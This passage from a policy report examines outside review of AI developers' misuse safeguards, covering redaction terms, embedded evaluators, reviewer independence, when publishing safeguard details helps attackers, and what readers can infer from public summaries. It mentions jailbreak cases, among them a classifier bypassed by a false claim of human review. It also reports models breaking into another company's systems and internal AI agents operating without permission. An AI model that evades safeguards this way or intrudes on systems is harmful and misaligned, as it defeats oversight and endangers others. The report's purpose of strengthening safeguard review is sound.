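This helped the institutes find serious flaws. One flaw let an attacker get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix the single weakness. The institutes also commented on the written case and identified where the threat models might need more evidence.

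Governments are well placed to judge a threat model, since they have intelligence about real attackers and experience handling secrets. But Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement whether the institutes could publish their own conclusions, and the company itself described what they found. OpenAI likewise reported the British institute's findings on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in its own system cards. The institutes' work made these products safer, but the public had to rely on the developers' descriptions of it.

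### How reviewers' terms changed in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has carried out many of the outside reviews. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

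The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved non-public information for publication. It could read an unfavourable private report about itself and leave, and the public would see only the results for the companies that stayed. That is worse than a redaction, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

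Some later work still gave the developer a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could block their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the METR reviewers made minor changes after it commented but kept their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators and expected different terms in future.

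METR set out its own approach in October. It accepts that a developer may redact a METR review, but wants the right to disclose that the review was redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR applied this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day on the same terms, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

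| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Developer's control over publication | What the reviewer can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Silent withdrawal; redaction of non-public information | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction, neither of them used | METR stated that there were none |
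| Automated research reviews, November 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Full report, apart from legal exceptions | Reviewers may not disclose confidential information | Answers to the four questions |

METR gained more freedom to discuss redactions during the year, but the developer could still redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company. The November terms let METR warn readers that evidence was missing but didn't help readers assess that evidence.

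METR hasn't yet applied this approach to misuse safeguards. Its list of posts, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026, all on sabotage, misalignment or automated research. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, would be a more natural choice for a biological safeguard report. But Anthropic consulted SecureBio on the threat model in its 2025 report, so SecureBio would partly be judging its own advice if it reviewed that threat model.

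Every additional reader is another possible source of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions would be even more important for a list of the most feasible weapons. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

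### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee and usually work in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces the practice in AI to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

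The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. They can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

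Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. The evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would also state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions, including the ones they shared with the company, which would close the gap in Anthropic's materiality question.

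Having evaluators work on site should also reduce the risk of leaks, because the company can supervise their access and limit what they take away. But evaluators are likely to see more commercial secrets on site than they would from outside. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

For misuse safeguards, the main advantage of an embedded evaluator would be access to records. Someone who reads a full safeguard report sees only what staff put in it. An embedded evaluator could check how long repairs took, how well the company vetted exempt customers, and whether the classifiers were running on every service. The last check might have exposed the contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapons filters. But Charnock and colleagues focus on how AI companies use their own models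 internally, and the three areas they recommend covering at a minimum do not include misuse safeguards.

### The objection that reviewers are not independent

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and cited bank supervision as a precedent.

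Gyges's most serious complaint is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks the same test should apply to the accountant's managers.

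METR has financial ties to AI companies too. It refuses cash from them for its services but accepts tokens for free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR is also linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR later separated. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

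METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges believes only a fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. On this view, even a completely independent METR couldn't keep track of what Anthropic was doing.

Finally, METR works at Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they are too difficult, and that the company could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the banking comparison in bad faith, but a poor comparison isn't evidence of bad faith.

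Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share a workplace, which are the kinds of ties METR disclosed. The rules also warn against teams whose success depends "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, but METR's account of its pilot suggests that weaker dependence can also influence a review. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design, including the option to leave silently, and had made it less willing to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but reluctance to contest redactions is a more serious problem because readers rely on the reviewer to contest them.

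### The replies

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial answer to the worry about friendly reviewers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether they investigated competently and reached a reasonable conclusion. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they would rely less on the evaluators' scientific judgment. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly reviewer.

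This works only to the extent that the evaluator can publish the evidence. In November, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders had limited ways to check METR's judgment. The problem may be worse for misuse safeguards, since some of the key evidence concerns how to make weapons. But misuse safeguards are easier to review in other respects. Cotra was writing about loss of control over AI, where she considers companies' claims too vague to verify. A claim about a classifier's error rate or how long it takes to fix a jailbreak is much more specific, and two evaluators with access to the same records should get similar answers.

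METR's finances and public disagreements with Anthropic weaken other parts of the objection. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should let it hire and rely less on free tokens. METR says it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could survive losing access to one company. It still depends on the industry as a whole, and a larger budget doesn't remove personal ties. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic publicly, concluding in November that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

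The objection that there are too few outside reviewers is strong against the idea that METR could supervise all of Anthropic, but weaker against a review of one safeguard report. A few specialists could read the full version of Anthropic's 25-page report from 2025 and check a sample of its claims against the records. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. More reviewers would add capacity, and a company would find it harder to silence all of them.

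None of these replies gives a reviewer the right to stay. The right to announce a withdrawal is a useful protection, because a company that has to expel an evaluator openly will at least face questions about why. A legal duty to admit auditors would be a stronger protection, and Illinois is introducing one form of it.

### What a board or trust adds

A board can do more than a reviewer about a weak report. OpenAI's board can reverse a deployment decision. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on employees' reports that the company may have broken its policy. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers, which gives Anthropic's management less scope to pick a lenient one.

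But board and trust members work largely from material that company staff prepare, and at Anthropic they normally receive it after executives have approved the report. Directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic doesn't require either body to publish its own assessment, so the public might not learn if a member found the case for the safeguards unconvincing.

Charnock and colleagues would therefore pair outside evaluators with a board or trust. The evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The company would have to publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. If the company's governance failed to resolve a particularly serious concern, the evaluators could eventually take it to the government.

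## Does publishing safeguard details help attackers?

Developers show full safeguard reports only to selected readers partly because they expect attackers to learn something from the details. Whether attackers would is a factual question, and the answer depends on the detail:

- the existence of a safeguard, such as a biology classifier
- the general method behind it
- its coverage, meaning the topics and requests it blocks
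- its measured failure rate
- a specific weakness that the developer hasn't repaired

Computer security researchers have argued about similar disclosures for decades and have both theory and data. The evidence from AI is thinner, and much of it comes from the developers themselves.

### Swire's model

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile a slogan used by many computer security experts, "there is no security through obscurity", with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which depends on two effects. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It may also help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Combining the two effects gives four cases. The examples in the last column apply the model to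 AI and are not Swire's.

| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | The general method behind a classifier |
| High | Low | Military | The exact list of requests a classifier blocks |
| High | High | Information sharing | An unrepaired jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that a company uses classifiers |

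Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may need to work only once, but attackers who can test a defence repeatedly and easily will discover what the defender was hiding. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face such repeated attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

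A classifier on a public chatbot resembles a firewall, because anyone can send it requests. But the developer can make probing harder by banning suspicious accounts, and can limit what attackers learn from each attempt by not explaining why it blocked a request. The classifier's details therefore stay secret longer if the developer monitors accounts well. Details of checks that run after a conversation ends may stay secret even longer, since the user doesn't see the result.

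Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, nobody can reach them privately, and nobody can order them to install a fix. These conditions often hold for ordinary software, but a company that hosts its own AI model can update the safeguards for every user at once, so the public doesn't need to know about a jailbreak to be protected from it. Other developers may need to know, but there are few enough of them to warn in private.

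### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, started from a model of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard to find. The model gives bug *i* a probability of e^(−Eᵢt) of remaining undetected after *t* tests. Adding up the effect of all the remaining bugs gives the approximate probability of a security failure:

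E ≈ K/t

Here K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the amount of testing halves the probability of failure.

Suppose that secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders have already tested the system with full access, an attacker without that access succeeds with probability K/(λt), so secrecy helps the defenders. But if the defenders also had to test without access, their t hours of testing removed only as many bugs as t/λ hours of open testing would have. The probability of failure is then K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again. With λ = 5, an attacker needs five times as long to find a given bug, but 10,000 hours of testing have removed only the bugs that 2,000 hours of open testing would have.

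The theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical methods to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. Anderson did not expect real systems to meet all these conditions, but the theorem is useful because it shows which differences between open and closed systems matter.

The answer also depends on who does the testing. Anderson argued that even if a software company's staff tested with full access, tens of thousands of outside testers without it would soon do far more testing, so the staff's advantage would hardly matter. That may be less true of AI classifiers. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human bounty entries in 2026, which suggests that developers can now do a lot of testing themselves. If they do most of it with full access, the same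 mathematical argument supports secrecy.

### How AI classifiers differ from the model

Weaknesses in classifiers are often related, so disclosing one can help attackers find many more, but a single redesign can also remove many at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), an Anthropic paper about its newer defences, identifies two broad classes of attack on the previous system and describes how the classifiers were redesigned to address them.

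Anderson gave an example of how much damage related weaknesses can do. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at the design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Publication evidently helped attackers, but secrecy had also left serious flaws undiscovered until then.

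The other assumptions fail too. Attackers don't search at random, because they learn from earlier attempts. Developers don't repair every weakness immediately, and Anthropic has said some fixes took longer than it hoped. There may also be too few serious weaknesses for reliable statistics, since Cunningham and colleagues counted 21 across four systems.

Rare bugs can give attackers a further advantage. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and should find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the same bug. If classifiers have many unrelated weaknesses of this kind, inviting more people to look for them won't help much. Redesigns that remove whole classes of weakness are more promising.

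### What happened when software flaws became public

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared two ways of disclosing software flaws: full disclosure, where the discoverer tells everyone as soon as possible, and limited disclosure, where the discoverer first tells the software company or security firms privately. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

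Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. It also increased the risk of a first attack after someone reported the flaw. These effects were larger when many other flaws were becoming public, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But the total number of attacks was about the same with or without full disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

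In LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham interpreted attackers giving up sooner as a sign that full disclosure also sped up countermeasures. This evidence is indirect, and they did not conclude that limited disclosure was better. The equal attack totals are also less reassuring for biological weapons than for ordinary intrusions, because a single early success could cause a catastrophe.

Other researchers disagreed about when to disclose vulnerabilities. According to Anderson, Eric Rescorla found that finding vulnerabilities reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all, and argued for delaying disclosure. Arora, Telang and Xu argued for faster disclosure or greater liability for software companies. Anderson had seen companies release fixes only after bad publicity, and thought little might get done without the threat of eventual publication. Even a deadline doesn't always work.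 One company spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

These findings may not apply to AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), a paper about publishing AI research, argues that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on factors such as whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would discover the knowledge independently. Developers can often fix jailbreaks, but there is no similar fix for a published weapon design.

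### Live scores and other inside knowledge

The most direct evidence that knowing a safeguard's details helps people defeat it comes from Anthropic's work with the American and British government institutes. Anthropic gave the institutes' testers direct access to classifier scores, which rate how suspicious an exchange is. In September 2025, the company reported that the scores helped testers find vulnerabilities faster because they could refine their attacks and do more targeted research.

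The finding fits Swire's model. Someone who sees only that the classifier blocked a request can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a score shows the difference. In Swire's terms, the score increases L. This is a good reason to hide live scores from ordinary users.

Anthropic said the confidential documents it gave the same testers, including the list of prohibited requests, helped them concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly". OpenAI had reported a similar effect with ChatGPT agent.

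But Anthropic didn't publish how much faster the testers worked or compare them with a group that lacked the information. It also gave them several kinds of help at once, including models without safeguards, so nobody can tell how much each document contributed. The result doesn't show that publishing an average failure rate would have a similar effect, because an average over thousands of past attempts doesn't tell attackers how their latest one did, as a live score does.

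People who read confidential safeguard reports become a security risk. In a paper on outside access to AI models, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can use safety classifiers may learn about weaknesses that would help adversaries if leaked. They suggest giving each evaluator only the information the job requires, using accounts that expire automatically, and logging which files people open. Some documents could stay in a reading room at the company. These measures would let an outside reviewer examine in detail what the safeguards cover without making that information public.

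### After Anthropic published its method

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic published the general method behind its classifiers. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports that an updated version refused an extra 0.38% of requests. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the public challenge that Anthropic opened the same day, in which a few participants got past all eight levels. Anthropic later ran a bounty programme by invitation only. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that this limit let the company give testers timely feedback.

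Cunningham and colleagues measured how well later systems resisted attacks. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Red-teaming queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
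| First redesign | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Four of the attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack on the first redesign got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants didn't find one in the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

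The rate of discovery therefore fell after Anthropic published its method. This is evidence against publication making a classifier useless, but it doesn't show that publication was harmless, because Anthropic was improving the system at the same time and there was no similar classifier with an unpublished method for comparison. The improvement in the last row is also uncertain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four weaknesses on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

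The tests also involved people who were trying to help Anthropic, so they don't show what malicious users did with the published method. Anthropic later reported that it knew of no highly effective public jailbreak in at least six months. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out attacks that people kept secret.

The 2026 paper described the new system's design in detail and illustrated how testers had defeated the old one. By then, Anthropic had designed the new system to resist those attacks. This resembles coordinated disclosure in computer security, in which researchers warn a developer privately and publish after it has had time to make repairs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, recommend that AI researchers learn from such practices. They accept that hiding the design of a well-protected system may make its flaws harder to find,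 but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it publicly.

### Publishing failure rates

Outsiders already publish measurements of how hard it is to defeat safeguards, and they do so without explaining the attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the models with the strongest safeguards required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request, with a 40-fold difference in one comparison.

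*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) named the products with weaker safeguards. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each below $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up of defences that other developers already used, so a company with a poor result could see what to improve.

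A ranking like this could direct attackers to the easiest target. But the test results don't show them how to defeat it, and at those prices a determined attacker could find out which products are weak without the ranking. A developer that hides its failure rate can't stop others from measuring it. Neither publication measured whether attackers changed their behaviour afterwards or whether developers fixed weaknesses faster.

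A detailed breakdown is riskier than an overall rate because it can show attackers where the safeguards are weak, such as in a particular language. The developer could publish the overall rate immediately and add the breakdown after fixing the weakness.

### Weaknesses that still work

The case for temporary secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that haven't been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, oppose publicly posting powerful jailbreaks before developers fix them, because malicious users could collect dangerous information in the meantime. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking.

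They also say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of attacks from only a few examples. Google disagrees and has said that such problems require long-term work. How long safeguard details should stay secret depends partly on who is right, but the companies publish too little about repair times for outsiders to tell.

Current confidentiality rules often still apply after the danger has passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's biological bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without permission, and that OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and also lets them warn other affected developers. Biological jailbreaks may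 need more careful editing before publication, but the cyber programme shows that Anthropic can accept reports without requiring permanent confidentiality.

Reporting a flaw privately doesn't guarantee that the company will fix it. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, along with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Publishing the method could endanger people, but keeping the failure secret would remove pressure to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would warn all affected companies and governments, set a deadline for repairs, and later publish statistics on repair times.

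The table ranks the details from least to most hazardous. Live scores have their own row because they help attackers in a way that average failure rates don't.

| Detail | Does the evidence support withholding it? | For how long? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a safeguard | No, for safeguards that users encounter directly | No delay needed | Whether announcing hidden monitoring deters attackers or helps them avoid it |
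| General method | Only weakly | No delay shown to be necessary | Whether Anthropic's classifiers would have been harder to defeat if it hadn't published the method |
| Overall failure rate | Only weakly; a detailed breakdown may be riskier | Publish the total at release; delay a breakdown that exposes a weak spot until its repair | Whether poor scores attract attackers or speed up repairs |
| Exact coverage | Yes, though the evidence doesn't isolate its effect | While the developer uses the same or similar rules | How quickly attackers can work out the coverage by probing |
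| Live classifier scores | Yes, from ordinary users | While the classifier or a close successor is in use | How much faster the scores made the government testers |
| Specific unrepaired weakness | Yes, most strongly | Until the developer has repaired it, checked for variations and warned others affected, with a deadline for action | How long repairs usually take and how often variations still work afterwards |

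## What can a reader infer from a summary alone?

When a developer keeps its full safeguard report confidential, most readers must rely on a public summary. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than buyers do and chooses what to tell them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of "persuasion games", in which sellers use verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

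### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal everything. Buyers assume a silent seller has something to hide, so any seller with better news has a reason to share it. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose five developers have tested their safeguards and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which, and they trust each developer according to the score they expect it to have.

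1. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing.
2. The three silent developers now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

The theory that readers can take missing figures as a sign of poor results depends on conditions that mostly don't hold for safeguard reports. Under that theory, when xAI published no figures for its biological filters in 2025, readers could have concluded that the figures were poor.

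### Where the theory fails

The theory assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever they reveal. But readers usually can't check a developer's statement that its safeguards are sufficient, so the developer with a score of 20 could publish the same statement as the developer with 100. Nearly all released products also receive favourable conclusions about their safeguards. OpenAI's own rules require such a finding before it releases a high-risk model, so readers who know the model was released learn little more from a summary that reports one.

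Unravelling also requires that disclosure not harm the developer, but a developer may have an innocent reason to withhold a result. Suppose a developer loses 25 points by publishing its score, because doing so helps attackers or rivals. The developer with 100 still publishes, and then so does the one with 80. The developer with 60 would be left with 35 if it published, less than the 40 that customers now expect of silent developers. It therefore stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the developer with 20.

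To infer anything from an omission, readers also need to know that the missing information exists. Suppose customers think there is an even chance that a developer never tested its safeguards, and expect untested safeguards to be average. They then can't distinguish a developer that hid a score of 20 or 40 from one that ran no test. They expect a silent developer's safeguards to score about 51, so a developer that scored 20 appears about 31 points better than it is. Anthropic's 2025 report left readers with this problem because it identified only two omissions.

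*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes another exception, in which a firm is unsure what its audience wants. An AI developer may face this problem when deciding whether to publish how much its classifier blocks. A high figure could reassure a government but put off biologists who want fewer refusals.

Even a true and checkable result can mislead readers who don't know how many tests the developer ran. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a seller who commits to one public test, can run more in private, and reveals only the results it likes. If buyers know the maximum number of extra tests, the seller can prove it is hiding nothing by showing that many results. If they are unsure of the number, they may suspect the seller of hiding bad results, and it can lose credibility.

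Dai and colleagues' main example is medicine, where drug companies register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. They cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 trials met a legal deadline for reporting results to American regulators.

A developer can also choose which red-teaming results to publish. If inadequate safeguards had a 30% chance of passing any one exercise, a developer that ran five independent exercises would have an 83% chance of getting at least one good result to publish. Disclosing the number of exercises would help, but someone with access to the developer's records would have to confirm the number.

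### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for any company.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a developer's safeguards are adequate. A favourable summary appears 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they are not. After seeing one, the reader's belief that the safeguards are adequate should be

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

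Suppose there are 200 developers, half of them with adequate safeguards. If 95 of the developers with adequate safeguards and 80 of those without them publish favourable summaries, a reader who picks one of the 175 summaries at random has a 54% chance of finding a developer with adequate safeguards. That is only four percentage points higher than before reading the summary, because most developers with inadequate safeguards also publish favourable summaries.

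Now suppose an outside reviewer reads every full report and publicly objects to 70% of the inadequate ones and none of the adequate ones. The reviewer objects to 56 of the 80 inadequate reports with favourable summaries, which leaves 24. A reader who sees a favourable summary and no objection can be about 80% confident that the developer has adequate safeguards, since 95 of the remaining 119 developers do.

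This gain shrinks if developers can veto a review without the public finding out. If they block a share *v* of the objections, the reader's belief becomes 95 / (95 + 24 + 56*v*).

| Share of objections blocked | Inadequate cases with no public objection | Belief that the safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 80% |
| A quarter | 38 | 71% |
| Half | 52 | 65% |
| Three quarters | 66 | 59% |
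| All | 80 | 54% |

If developers block half of a reviewer's objections, that reviewer is no more useful to the public than one who catches half as many problems but can always publish. If developers can block every objection, the public learns nothing from the review, although the review may still help the company improve its safeguards.

Letting reviewers announce that a developer has blocked their review would restore much of the lost information. Readers could then treat a blocked review as a warning and have more confidence in the published ones. The warning would be weaker if developers also blocked favourable reviews for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

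False alarms matter less in this example. If the reviewer also objected to 10% of the adequate cases, a reader who saw no objection could still be 78% confident that the case was adequate.

Reporting rules could also make the summary itself more informative by making it harder to write a convincing one when safeguards are inadequate. If only 40 of the 100 developers with inadequate safeguards managed it, the reader's belief would rise to 70% without any reviewer.

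### What a reporting standard can add

The most developed set of such rules covers tests of what models can do, rather than tests of their safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The items fall into six groups:

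- the threat that each test is relevant to
- how the developer built and graded the test
- how it drew out the model's full abilities
- the model's results
- comparisons, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. The developer has to put the information in one document, so a reader doesn't have to search for it elsewhere.

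STREAM allows developers to leave out hazardous details if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party. It also shows how a redacted passage can remain useful. In one invented example, the developer hides the pathogen and laboratory steps in a test question and its answer, but readers can still see the type of task, the rough length of the missing passages, and that the question was of about average difficulty.

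Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but none met the other seven. No company gave an example question, fully explained how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

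One case shows how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran the version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used but not how the choice might have affected the result.

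McCaslin and colleagues left red-teaming out of the first version but expected many of the same requirements to matter for it. The items below carry over most directly to misuse safeguards.

| STREAM item | Equivalent in a safeguard summary |
|---|---|
| Threat model for each test | Which routes to misuse the tests cover, and whether any route has no test |
| Exact model version | Whether testers attacked the released safeguards or earlier ones |
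| Safeguards active during testing | Which layers were running, and how long testers spent trying to get past them |
| Methods for drawing out abilities | Testers' expertise, tools and access, without attack methods that still work |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Number of exercises and attempts, with margins of error |
| Results under other conditions | How results change when a layer is switched off |
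| Evidence behind the conclusion | Which results the company relied on most |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | For example, how many universal jailbreaks would have delayed the launch |
| Near-term predictions | How well the company expects the safeguards to hold up over the next few months |
| Time to consider the results | Days between the last test results and release |
| Disagreements | Whether staff disputed the conclusion, and how the company responded |

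The layer-by-layer results are the main one of these items that might have to wait until the safeguards are repaired. The items on answer keys and human test scores are less relevant, although readers would still want to know who decided whether a jailbroken answer was dangerous.

The most valuable addition to a summary would probably be a failure condition set in advance. A developer could record with a government institute that it would delay release if testers found a universal jailbreak in fewer than 100 hours, and later publish both the condition and the result. Without that commitment, the developer could see a result of 60 hours and then decide it was good enough. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in companies' safety policies, where phrases such as "may consider" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

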